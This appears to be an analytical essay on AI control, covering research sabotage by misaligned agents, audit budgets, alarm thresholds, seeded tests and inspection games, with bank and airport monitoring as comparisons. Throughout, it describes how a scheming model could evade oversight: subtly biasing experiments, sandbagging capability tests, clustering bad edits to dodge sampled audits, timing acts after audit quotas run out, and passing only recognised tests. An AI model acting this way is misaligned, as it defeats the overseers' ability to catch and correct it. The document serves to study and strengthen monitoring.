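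The attempt is hard to see if the agent is allowed to use the data. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection. The scenario describes misuse, but a misaligned agent with the same access could leave logs that look just as normal. The agencies' remedy is to require approval before anything leaves the network, which works against both misuse and misalignment. Approval also slows every legitimate outgoing message, so the company has a reason to make exceptions.

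### When the harm looks like good work

In the third case, an agent helps a company compare two ways of training a safer model. It runs the better method with slightly unsuitable settings, so the worse method looks better. No files are missing and no data has leaked. Premise 3 holds fairly well, because the team can run the experiment again. In the discussion of Kulveit's post, one commenter noted that catching this kind of sabotage afterwards may be about as good as catching the attempt, if people can reverse it. But someone has to suspect the result before the company relies on it, and people have little reason to suspect a plausible result.

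In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) argues that results like this don't require bad intent. In the route to catastrophe he thinks most likely, a company uses a model of roughly human ability to work out how to make a much more capable one safe. The model produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, and the company builds on it. His example is a screenshot of "baby peacock" pictures, some of which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who had never seen one couldn't easily tell which pictures were fake.

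In one of Wentworth's scenarios, a researcher examines a model with clever tools and concludes that it isn't scheming, meaning deliberately and secretly working against its developers. Even if the researcher is right, the model's research may still be wrong and therefore unsafe to use. For this kind of harm, checking the model's motives can't replace being able to judge its research.

A commenter asked whether people could test such a model on problems with easily verified solutions, such as long-standing puzzles in physics. Wentworth replied that the same model could make real breakthroughs there and still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, and when work is hard to verify, evaluators have predictable biases that a model can learn to satisfy. The experiment in which human feedback made answers more convincing but no more correct gives this some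 support. Good results on easily verified problems would still be evidence of the model's ability, but weaker evidence of how well it handles problems that are hard to verify.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who introduced AI control, counts getting useful research out of a model as a control problem only if the model is scheming. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argued that researchers should study the scheming and non-scheming cases separately because the techniques are somewhat different. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but a reviewer looking at a wrong result doesn't know whether the model was scheming, and she needs enough skill and time to find the mistake in either case.

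In the fourth case, nobody finds the faulty result, and the company uses it to train its next model. Perhaps it also lets the current model write some of the code for the next model's monitors. The company can still retrain from an earlier version, but that may take months, and by then customers may depend on the new model. The company can therefore lose its chance to recover while everything appears to be going well.

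Errors can also accumulate across generations of models. Wentworth points out that if there are several generations between today's models and far more capable ones, each has to help make the next one safe. For example, if each generation independently has a 90% chance of passing on sound safety work, the chance that five in a row do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The true chance could be higher, because a later generation might find an earlier mistake, or lower, because a flaw in one generation may make flaws in the next more likely.

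Hidden flaws may not affect all research equally. A commenter, elifland, suggested that capabilities research, which makes models more able, may be harder to do badly on purpose because its results are easier to measure. A company can soon tell whether a new training method has made a model better at programming, but it can't tell nearly as easily whether a new safety method will work in an untested situation. The next model could therefore become more capable on schedule while the checks on it fell behind, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

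It isn't clear that a misaligned model would want this. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that a much more capable successor might be as dangerous to the model as to people, unless the model could ensure that its successors shared its aims or would bargain with it. He could think of scenarios in which the model would rather sabotage safety research and others in which it would rather sabotage capabilities research, and he saw no reason to think either more likely.

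### Honest error and adversarial action

Even where all five premises seem to hold, the comparison with Rasmussen may be misleading. He wrote about errors that people make while working honestly. A worker who makes such an error usually wants to know about it and can learn from it, and Rasmussen thought people acquire skill this way. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) describes a similar idea of error tolerance from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wanted operators to be able to monitor their own performance.

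An adversarial model would sabotage an experiment deliberately, so it may avoid any error that someone would notice and do harm only where the checks are weak. Its developers would then see no errors to learn from. A fall in detected errors usually means that an honest worker is improving, but with a possible adversary it could also mean that the harmful actions are getting harder to find.

Computer security has long treated random faults and deliberate attacks as different problems. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which suffers random faults, with "Satan's computer", a name he takes from Anderson and Roger Needham. On Satan's computer, an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time. Schneier notes that engineers have designed many critical programs to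 withstand random faults, but he regards security as an entirely different problem.

A small calculation shows how different the effects can be. An agent runs 100 experiments on a safety method, and a mistake in each one moves the score by two points. If the mistakes are honest and equally likely to raise or lower the score, they mostly cancel out. The typical error in the average is about

2 / √100 = 0.2 points.

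If the agent lowers every score on purpose, the average is wrong by the full two points, ten times as much. A reviewer who checked one experiment would find a two-point mistake in either case. Honest mistakes can also all go in the same direction, as when an instrument is miscalibrated, so a consistent bias doesn't prove intent. But a company that assumed its errors were random would trust the average far too much.

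Security engineers reply that they never depended on errors being unintentional. According to *System Security*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, a secure system should deliver what its users need despite both intentional and unintentional adversity, and should enforce constraints on behaviour. Leveson, who had helped show that separately written programs tend to fail together, takes a similar view of safety. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (2019), she defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned loss, including one that someone caused on purpose. She defines a hazard, or vulnerability, as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. An engineer's task is then to keep the system out of that state.

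On this definition, a company has a hazard whenever one agent can both change the customer database and delete its backups, even if no agent has ever done so. Staff can remove the hazard by revoking either permission, without having to judge what the agent wants.

Dobbe applies the same reasoning to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the road. Investigators found that the system was not designed to identify such a truck and could not do so. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either make the system able to detect predictable dangers of this kind or allow its use only where its errors can't create a hazard. The second remedy would protect a driver even if nobody could explain why the system had missed a particular truck.

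The reply also shifts the learning from the agent to the organisation. If an agent accidentally deletes a file and staff discover that it had no backup, they have found a gap that a hostile agent could have exploited, and they can fix it even if the agent learns nothing. Honest errors reveal only some of these gaps, because an adversary may choose a method that no honest worker would come across. Staff therefore also have to look for hazards themselves, without waiting for an incident.

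Constraining unsafe actions whatever their cause helps only where people can recognise an unsafe action. It answers the objection well for the backed-up system and fairly well for confidential data, because the company can describe the dangerous action in advance. A computer can enforce a rule against deleting backups and a rule that nothing leaves the network without approval, though a person has to judge whether each message is harmless. It can't enforce a rule that research must be as good as an honest researcher would have made it, because nobody has the honest result to compare it with. To recognise a breach, reviewers would have to redo much of the research or know the subject well enough to see what was wrong.

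### The capability margin as a new boundary

Rasmussen's workers couldn't easily see the safety boundary. One attraction of AI control is that developers don't have to see misalignment, but they do have to know whether their checks are still stronger than the model's ability to get round them. The capability margin is the difference between the two. If it disappears, premise 4 is false, and the deployment is safe only as long as the model behaves well.

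Control's advocates acknowledge this. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Shlegeris quoted an earlier essay he had helped write, according to which such methods depend on "a sufficiently small gap in capabilities" between a company's trusted overseers, which can be people or weaker models, and its most capable models. According to the essay, keeping a wildly superintelligent system safe would probably require alignment or something else beyond watching the system from outside. Both sides therefore agree that control has a limit, though another commenter doubted that it would stop working all at once. He expected control to become harder as models improved, and to restrict what people could safely get out of them.

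Task length gives a rough idea of how quickly the margin could close. Suppose a company's reviewers can reliably find faults in work that would take a human expert up to eight hours, and its agents can currently do two-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks the agents can do doubles every four months, they will reach the reviewers' limit in eight months. If the company has underestimated its agents and they can already do four-hour tasks, it has only four months. A real margin could close sooner or later than this, because the length of a task isn't the same as the skill needed to hide a fault in it. But a modest mistake in measuring the model can still halve the time available to strengthen the checks.

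Dobbe's account of system safety helps explain why a mistaken belief about the margin is dangerous. To control a process, a person or machine needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an understanding of how it behaves. Leveson found that accidents often occur when this understanding doesn't match the process. A monitoring team could have a clear goal, a working off switch and complete logs, and still fail because it believed an agent lacked an ability it had recently gained.

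In some ways the capability margin is easier to measure than misalignment. A developer can ask people, or models it trusts, to try to defeat the checks and see how often they succeed. It can also ask the untrusted model to try, but the result is informative only if the model does its best. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity to hide their true capabilities and intentions. A model that deliberately did badly would make the margin look wider than it was, so the developer's estimate would depend partly on the model's motives, which the developer had hoped to ignore.

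Even after a poor result, developers can plan for the best performance the model has shown anywhere, assume that it can do somewhat more, and reduce its access when they are unsure. These steps leave more room for error but don't show how much is needed. The uncertainty is now about how the model's abilities compare with the checks, rather than about its aims, and people can measure part of that comparison.

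The margin matters less for some safeguards than for others. A backup on a disconnected disk is safe even from a very clever agent, provided that the agent can't persuade someone to plug the disk in. A network barrier has to withstand the model's skill at breaking into computers, but engineers can simplify the barrier, test it and close routes they don't need. Research reviewers have to match the model's skill at research, which the company keeps trying to improve. A developer could therefore reasonably stop relying on control for an agent that designs safety methods but keep relying on it for an agent that updates computers, and a single verdict for the whole model would hide this difference.

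The six agencies quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance* advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Following this advice would keep most organisations well within the safety margin, but doing so is much harder for an AI company that wants agents to do its research.

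### Whether control invites riskier deployment

A company with better checks may use the added protection to give a model more access. Kulveit worries about a similar effect on society as a whole. He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected once a year, once in five years and once in ten. It can't hold back a 50-year flood, and might even burst and make one worse. Because the river seems safe, people build houses beside it. The chance of at least one 50-year flood in 30 years is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰).

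Kulveit thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If it is going badly, control may mainly prevent moderately large incidents, leaving minor ones that change nothing and disasters too large to recover from. He thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned model, wider society would have stopped it anyway and taken the danger more seriously afterwards. He points to aviation, where regulators often acted on known problems only after people had died.

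One critic of Kulveit's argument thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. A model that sabotaged a company's research, or secretly ran copies of itself on the company's computers, might cause nothing that outsiders would notice, so if the company didn't catch it, nobody would. This is a strong reply, because Kulveit's argument depends on incidents large enough to alarm the public but small enough to survive, and many of the failures that worry control researchers may never produce one. Another commenter objected on ethical grounds to leaving houses unprotected because of what their owners' neighbours might build later.

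Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team that catches a model misbehaving knows something the public doesn't. He expected companies to issue bland statements that their safety systems had worked as designed, and he asked whether any of them would shut down after catching a new model sabotaging its work.

OpenAI's conduct since then is mixed evidence on this question. After its monitors caught the isolation failure of September 2026, the company paused some of its training and later published an account. That response was well short of a shutdown but considerably more than a bland statement. However, the company was already under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, harming someone else. It is hard to know whether the September alarm would have led to a pause without that break-in, which is the kind of mid-sized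 warning that Kulveit feared control would prevent.

Control's defenders also argue that it gives companies more time. If a company can keep using misaligned models without letting them do serious damage, it may catch them often enough to understand what went wrong, or get useful safety research out of them. Critics in the discussion of Wentworth's post pointed out that the company can use the same models to speed up capabilities research, in which case safety research might not catch up. Some wanted advocates of control to call for a pause in developing superintelligence as well. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, but that this didn't make the objection wrong. He has said that control "isn't a complete game plan".

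How much the extra time is worth depends on what people do with it. Another commenter on Wentworth's post made up some numbers to explore this: a 10% chance of catastrophe from early, roughly human-level systems, and a 99% chance from the superintelligent ones that follow. The chance of surviving both is

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%.

Perfect control of the early systems would raise the chance of surviving both the early and later dangers only to 1%. The commenter still thought control was worth billions of dollars because so much was at stake. But if people used the time to halve the later danger to about 50%, that chance would be about 45% even with no improvement in control.

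## How audit budgets and alarm thresholds set the margin of safety

A developer that relies on AI control has to decide how much of a model's work to review. Its audit budget is the share or number of outputs it can review with its available staff, computing power and time. Its alarm threshold is the suspicion score above which a monitor sends an action for review or stops it. A manager can change either quickly without customers noticing any difference in the product. The developer can calculate how much protection each change adds or removes.

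### What a random audit can catch

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer records and corrupts one of them every day. Staff review a random share *a* of its edits, and when they review a corrupted record they recognise the problem with probability *r*. Their chance of catching any particular bad edit is then *ar*, so it gets past them with probability 1 − *ar*. If the agent makes *k* bad edits, they all get past with probability (1 − *ar*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

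1 − (1 − *ar*)^*k*.

Suppose also that *r* is 80% and that the company keeps backups for 30 days. Staff must then catch the agent within about 30 bad edits, before the last clean copy expires.

| Share audited | Chance of catching a single bad edit | Chance of catching at least one of 30 | Average number of bad edits up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 4% | 71% | 25 |
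| 2% | 1.6% | 38% | 62.5 |

At 10%, the company will probably discover the problem while it can still restore everything, but at 2% it probably won't. The middle row matches OpenAI's 5% random sample of activity its classifiers haven't flagged, but the 80% is an assumption, not OpenAI's figure.

The formula also assumes that detections are independent, so the chance of catching one bad edit doesn't depend on whether staff caught the others. This may overstate the chance of catching the agent. Suppose the agent always uses the same trick, and there is an 80% chance that reviewers can recognise it every time and a 20% chance that they never can. With a 10% audit, the chance of catching at least one of 30 bad edits falls from 92% to 77%, and it can't rise above 80% however many edits the agent corrupts. Sampling whole sessions instead of individual edits can also lower the chance of detection.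 If staff audit 10% of sessions and the agent makes all 30 bad edits in one session, they have at most a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

Random audits therefore suit harm that an agent repeats, if the company can survive the first few instances. To stop a single disastrous act, such as sending the whole customer database to a stranger, the company has to block the action or review every case before it takes effect. Even full review would miss one case in five if *r* were 80%, so blocking is better where the harm can't be undone and the agent doesn't need the permission.

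### How coverage shrinks without a cut

A fixed audit budget covers a smaller share of an agent's work as the agent's output grows. Five reviewers who can each check 200 edits a day cover 10% of the work when the agent makes 10,000 edits a day, but only 2% when it makes 50,000.

Combined American imports of food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco products grew almost that much in a decade. Food Safety News' *Hamburg Testifies Before House on New Import System* (2011) reports that the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Congress the agency expected nearly 24 million shipments of the products it regulates that year, up from about 6 million a decade earlier. If the FDA had examined the same number of shipments every year, the share it examined would have fallen by three-quarters. Food Safety News' *GAO Recommends FDA Shift Import Safety Approach Under FSMA* (2012)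 reports that the FDA examined about 2.2% of import entries in 2011 and inspected 1,002 of more than 270,000 registered foreign food facilities. At that rate, inspecting every facility once would take about 270 years.

The audit rate for individual tax returns in the United States fell mainly because the tax agency, the IRS, did fewer audits, not because people filed more returns. Between tax years 2010 and 2019, the number of returns rose from 142 million to nearly 157 million, while audits fell from about 1.27 million to fewer than 387,000, according to Morvillo Abramowitz's *IRS Audit Capacity* (2022). The audit rate fell from 0.9% to 0.25%. If the IRS had kept doing 1.27 million audits, the rate would have fallen only to 0.8%. GAO's *Trends of IRS Audit Rates and Results for Individual Taxpayers by Income* (2022) reports that IRS officials blamed the decline primarily on reduced staffing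 after funding cuts.

The cuts reduced audit rates most for people with incomes of $200,000 or more, because those audits are generally more complex and need staff, whereas the IRS can largely automate audits of people with lower incomes. A developer short of reviewers could easily do the same, keeping the automated checks and dropping the expert ones, which are the most likely to find research that a model has made subtly worse.

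Growth doesn't always reduce the chance of discovering a problem. If bad edits grow in proportion to the total, from 30 to 150, a 2% audit has a 91% chance of catching at least one. But it misses about 148 of them on average, compared with about 28 when staff audited 10% of the smaller total. If an adversarial agent instead kept its bad edits at 30 while its honest work grew, which it could do, the company's chance of catching any would fall to 38%.

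### Alarm thresholds and rare events

A monitor sends an action for review when it looks suspicious enough to pass the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad actions but raises more false alarms. How severe this trade-off is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad.

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 20 are bad. Five reviewers can each investigate 100 alarms a day. The table gives invented figures for the same monitor at three thresholds.

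| Alarm threshold | Bad actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Bad actions reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 20 | 10,000 (1%) | 0.2% | About 1 |
| Medium | 12 of 20 | 400 (0.04%) | 3% | 12 |
| High | 6 of 20 | 90 (0.009%) | 6% | 6 |

At the low threshold, the reviewers can investigate only about 5% of the alarms, so it is less cautious than it looks. If they pick alarms at random, they see about one bad action a day. Starting with the highest scores would work better, but that amounts to raising the threshold. The medium threshold is the best of the three for a team of five.

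If the company then cuts the team to one reviewer, she can keep up with the alarms only at the high threshold, and she never sees 14 of the 20 bad actions. The number of reviewers therefore determines the threshold, even if nobody has decided that missing 14 bad actions is acceptable.

Computer security has long faced this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions, and has one security officer who also has other duties. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate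 limits how well such a system can work, and doubted that detectors could get it low enough. He believed that an officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, as the guards at the Y-12 uranium site apparently did.

Axelsson acknowledged that the rates in this argument were assumptions. A badly misaligned model might misbehave often enough that a larger share of the alarms it triggers would be real. But Axelsson also expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, which would make real alarms an even smaller share of all alarms.

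Reviewers become less reliable when what they are looking for is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the audit formula, *r* would fall from 93% to 70%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that studies consistently find the searchers start to demand more evidence before they report a target, in effect raising their own alarm threshold. They mostly keep the ability to tell a target from something harmless. Both novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, show this shift. These experiments used pictures, and people who read an agent's logs may behave differently. Still, a reviewer who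 has just dismissed 400 false alarms has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too.

### Why weaker checks can look safer

After a company cuts its audits, the results often look better because the audits catch fewer bad edits. If an agent makes 30 bad edits a month, a 10% audit catches 2.4 of them on average, while a 2% audit catches about 0.5 and has a 62% chance of catching none all month. A manager who sees lower costs and no incidents may conclude that the old budget was wasteful, much as uneventful landings made longer greasing intervals seem safe before the Alaska Airlines crash.

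An audit that finds nothing is some evidence that the agent is behaving well. How strong that evidence is depends on how much of the work staff audit and how well reviewers recognise bad edits. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent makes 30 bad edits a month, and that otherwise it makes none. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad edits they see. Under the earlier formula for a model that passes a test, a month without a catch lowers the 10% to about 0.9% if staff audited 10% of the work, but only to 6.4% if they audited 2%. If reviewers can't recognise any bad edits, a month without a catch is no evidence about the agent.

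### Seeded tests and the rule of three

A company can find out how much its checks miss by running seeded tests, in which staff plant known bad items in the normal flow of work and count how many the checks catch. To test the whole process, they plant the items among the agent's edits before anyone draws the sample. Handing the items straight to the reviewers measures only *r*, so the result can look good even if the audit covers almost nothing.

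Many countries require something similar in airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was a test. Those whose monthly score falls below the standard must take more training.

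Reviewers who catch all 300 seeded items may still miss some attacks in practice. If their true miss rate is *x* and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *x*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than that. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

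Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their keyhole operations had no serious complications. None of the published series they examined had a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series were so small that the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one and 12 in 100 in another. The same rule gives the limit of about 1 in 6,700 for data falsification by OpenAI's Astra model.

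Seeding, or planting known bad items to test reviewers, takes time away from real work. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad items, staff would have to plant 3,000 and reviewers would have to catch them all. This would take 30 days for a reviewer who can handle 100 alarms a day. A company trying to save money may therefore drop these tests, even though they would have revealed the effects of its other cuts.

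Seeded items may also make reviewers better at spotting problems. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among tilted and offset Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches, and the students missed fewer when the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a T and then showed the students where it was. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan, so a company shouldn't assume that seeding can replace a second reviewer.

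### The airport tests of 2015

It takes hundreds of tests to show that misses are rare, but far fewer to show that they are common. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials who had heard the results (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN (WTVR, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). In one test, screeners patted down a tester who had set off the metal detector but missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

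If the 70 tests were representative, the true miss rate was probably between 88% and 99%. It is less clear that they were representative. In 2013 the head of the TSA told Congress that such testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, so the high failure rate might have shown only that the tests were unusually hard. But John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, said the testers were ordinary auditors. The Washington Times (2015) noted that this undercut the department's explanation.

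The government classified the detailed results. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress that November, Roth (2015) could say only that they were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across the eight airports in his audit (the first news reports had said dozens). He blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were missing. He also said that earlier tests of checked baggage had found no improvement in five years despite more than $550 million of investment, so the money spent on checks is a poor measure of how much they catch.

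According to Defense Daily, Roth told another hearing that the TSA's own covert tests had produced very similar results. The agency had measured the problem before outsiders did but still hadn't fixed it.

### What seeded items leave out

Staff can plant only the kinds of bad acts they have thought of, and an adversary can choose others. Suppose 90% of planted items are altered files, which reviewers always catch, and 10% are subtly biased experiments, which they catch half the time. The reviewers would catch 95% of planted items overall, but they would miss half the bad acts of a misaligned model that only biased experiments.

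Becker and colleagues found that practice with planted items also carries over poorly to other targets. When students looked for both a T and an O, the planted searches helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Reviewers who constantly see seeded file deletions may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting biased research.

The problem is worse when the reviewer is an untrusted model. It might recognise the seeded items as tests, report every one and let other bad work through. A high score would then show that the model can find such faults, but not that it reports them when it does not recognise a test.

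A company can partly address this by reporting results separately for each kind of bad act and planning around the worst one. It can also ask outsiders to design new seeds, or adapt them from real incidents. Even so, the rule of three applies only to acts like those in the tests.

### Whether audits deter a model

Audits of people prevent some offences and catch others, because a taxpayer who may be audited has a reason to be honest. Game theorists have studied this since the arms control talks of the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may have an interest in breaking. Ideally, the inspector finds an inspection schedule that makes breaking it unattractive. By 2002, the theory also covered accounting and environmental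 surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

In the simplest case, suppose a clerk gains *G* from an undetected fraud and loses *L* if auditors catch it. Fraud doesn't pay if

*arL* > (1 − *ar*)*G*.

With *r* at 80%, the penalty has to be more than 11.5 times the gain under a 10% audit, and more than 61.5 times the gain under a 2% audit. A company that cuts its audits will therefore detect less, and it will also deter less unless it can make the penalty much harsher.

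Timing matters if the clerk can see when the inspector has been. Suppose the inspector can visit on only one of two days, and the clerk wants to commit one fraud, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the inspector is there. Let *x* be the chance of a visit on day one. Fraud on day one is worth (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*, on average. If the clerk waits, a visit on day one leaves day two free for a fraud worth 1. If there was no visit, the clerk knows that the inspector is coming and stays honest. Waiting is therefore worth *x*. The inspector does best by making the two options equally attractive:

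1 − 2*x* = *x*, so *x* = 1/3.

Tossing a coin would be worse for the inspector, because the clerk could wait and gain 1/2 on average instead of 1/3.

This is the smallest version of a game that *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves for any number of periods and inspections, and for several violations with different rewards. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain, but nothing deters it once they run out. A company that reviews exactly 1,000 edits a day should therefore keep the agent from finding out when the quota is used up, or decide at random, separately for each edit, whether to review it.

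Much of this may not apply to a model. The clerk wants to keep her job and stay out of prison. A developer can retrain a model, restrict it or shut it down, but these are penalties only if the model prefers to avoid them and takes that preference into account when it acts. A model with such preferences might be quite easy to deter, especially if one copy's misbehaviour led the developer to withdraw every copy. A model that cared only about finishing its current task might not be deterred at all. A model that could get everything it wanted from a single act would not be deterred either, because no later penalty would matter to it.

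Penalties can also backfire, because a model trained against the bad acts that auditors catch may learn to hide such acts, which lowers *r* for later ones. Von Stengel's game avoids this problem by ending when the inspector catches a violation, since a known offender may face much tighter surveillance. A developer can similarly restrict the model after the first serious catch, whether or not the prospect of restriction deters it. But until there is good evidence that audits change a model's choices, the developer should set the audit budget by how much the audits would catch if the model ignored them.

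## How banks and platforms let monitoring follow cost

American banks must monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering and send the government a suspicious activity report when they find any. In a large bank, software screens the payments and raises alerts, and investigators decide which alerts justify a report. The task resembles monitoring an untrusted AI model, since a few harmful acts are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones and the people behind them want to escape notice. Court papers from two American banks show in unusual detail how managers fitted this monitoring to their budgets. Leaked documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggest that it did something similar when policing advertisers.

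A company can weaken its monitoring by cutting the budget, raising the alarm threshold, narrowing coverage so that some activity never reaches the monitor, or no longer measuring what the monitor misses. A budget cut alone is visible because unread alerts pile up. Managers can clear the backlog by hiring people, but also by raising the threshold or narrowing coverage. If they also stop measuring misses, nobody can tell what the monitor no longer catches.

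### U.S. Bank stops looking below the line

In 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company of U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, and agreed to defer the case. U.S. Bancorp (2018) accepted in that agreement that the bank had installed new monitoring software in 2004 and, on the vendor's advice, set one tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. Unlike a threshold, a fixed quota does not produce more alerts when suspicious payments increase.

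The bank grew over the next five years, but it cut its monthly alert quota from 1,500 to 500. Staff usually gave the sensible reason that they wanted investigators to spend their time on a second set of tools, rules that looked for particular patterns and were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice) set off alerts about wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

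A committee of compliance staff set the limits, but it had only about 30 investigators. In its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, blamed the shortage partly on the chief compliance officer, who fitted the monitoring to the staff he had. In December 2009 the head of the bank's anti-money-laundering work warned him that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". The bank was on course to file 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, but staff had grown by only 15.6%. After getting no answer, the head of anti-money-laundering wrote again in April 2010, and the bank hired two investigators several months later.

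From at least 2007, the bank's investigators also measured directly what it was missing by looking into samples of alerts that fell just short of the limits. The December 2009 memo reported that 17 of 47 such cases, or 36%, had led to a suspicious activity report (the memo mistakenly gave 26%). By November 2011, the rates for the four rules tested were between 30% and 80%. These results meant that the bank's limits were much too tight, because a well-placed threshold leaves out only cases that are hardly worth investigating.

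In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the official minutes was that most of the customers concerned would cross the threshold later and be reviewed then. The employee who came up with this reason had looked at only a small sample of customers, fewer than half of whom had later crossed the threshold. U.S. Bancorp accepts that it stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to pursue. The man who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to read them.

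A new head of anti-money-laundering work arrived that year and ordered an end to the monthly quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a score threshold, but they set the threshold to still produce about 500 alerts a month. The caps on the busiest rules stayed until 2014.

Another of the bank's settings shows why such savings are more dangerous when there is an adversary. Once an account had triggered an alert under one of the rules, it could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. With honest customers, this would mostly have avoided duplicates. A launderer who knew about the setting could have triggered one alert with a payment he could explain, then moved money for three months. According to FinCEN, the bank found in a limited review of three rules that the setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

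Investigators, their managers and the chief compliance officer knew about the alert caps, but the chief executive may not have. In 2013 the new compliance managers prepared a presentation for him that described the caps as a danger to the bank, and the chief compliance officer removed those references.

The practice ended after a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of the limits in early 2014 and began asking questions. Some staff gave incomplete answers for months. The new head of anti-money-laundering work then told the new chief risk officer, who had been led to believe otherwise, that the regulator had never known about the limits. Outside lawyers investigated, and the bank lifted the limits. It later rechecked six months of payments without them, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more suspicious activity reports, covering $719 million. In *Manhattan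 U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York put the main penalty at $528 million. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improving its monitoring.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) describes the bank's "flat cost paradigm", under which senior executives expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year even as revenue grew. The two executives responsible for anti-money-laundering work in the United States applied the policy to that work and listed this among their achievements in their performance reviews. The bank spent less on that work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

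FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports a backlog of more than 70,000 unread alerts in 2018. (TD has admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's findings.) Reports to the board of TD's American parent company marked the investigation teams as "red", and the board heard that understaffing was a root cause. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering proposed, among other things, finding "opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". That would lower *r* in the earlier audit formula. The bank also hired more staff, and by 2020 the status was green.

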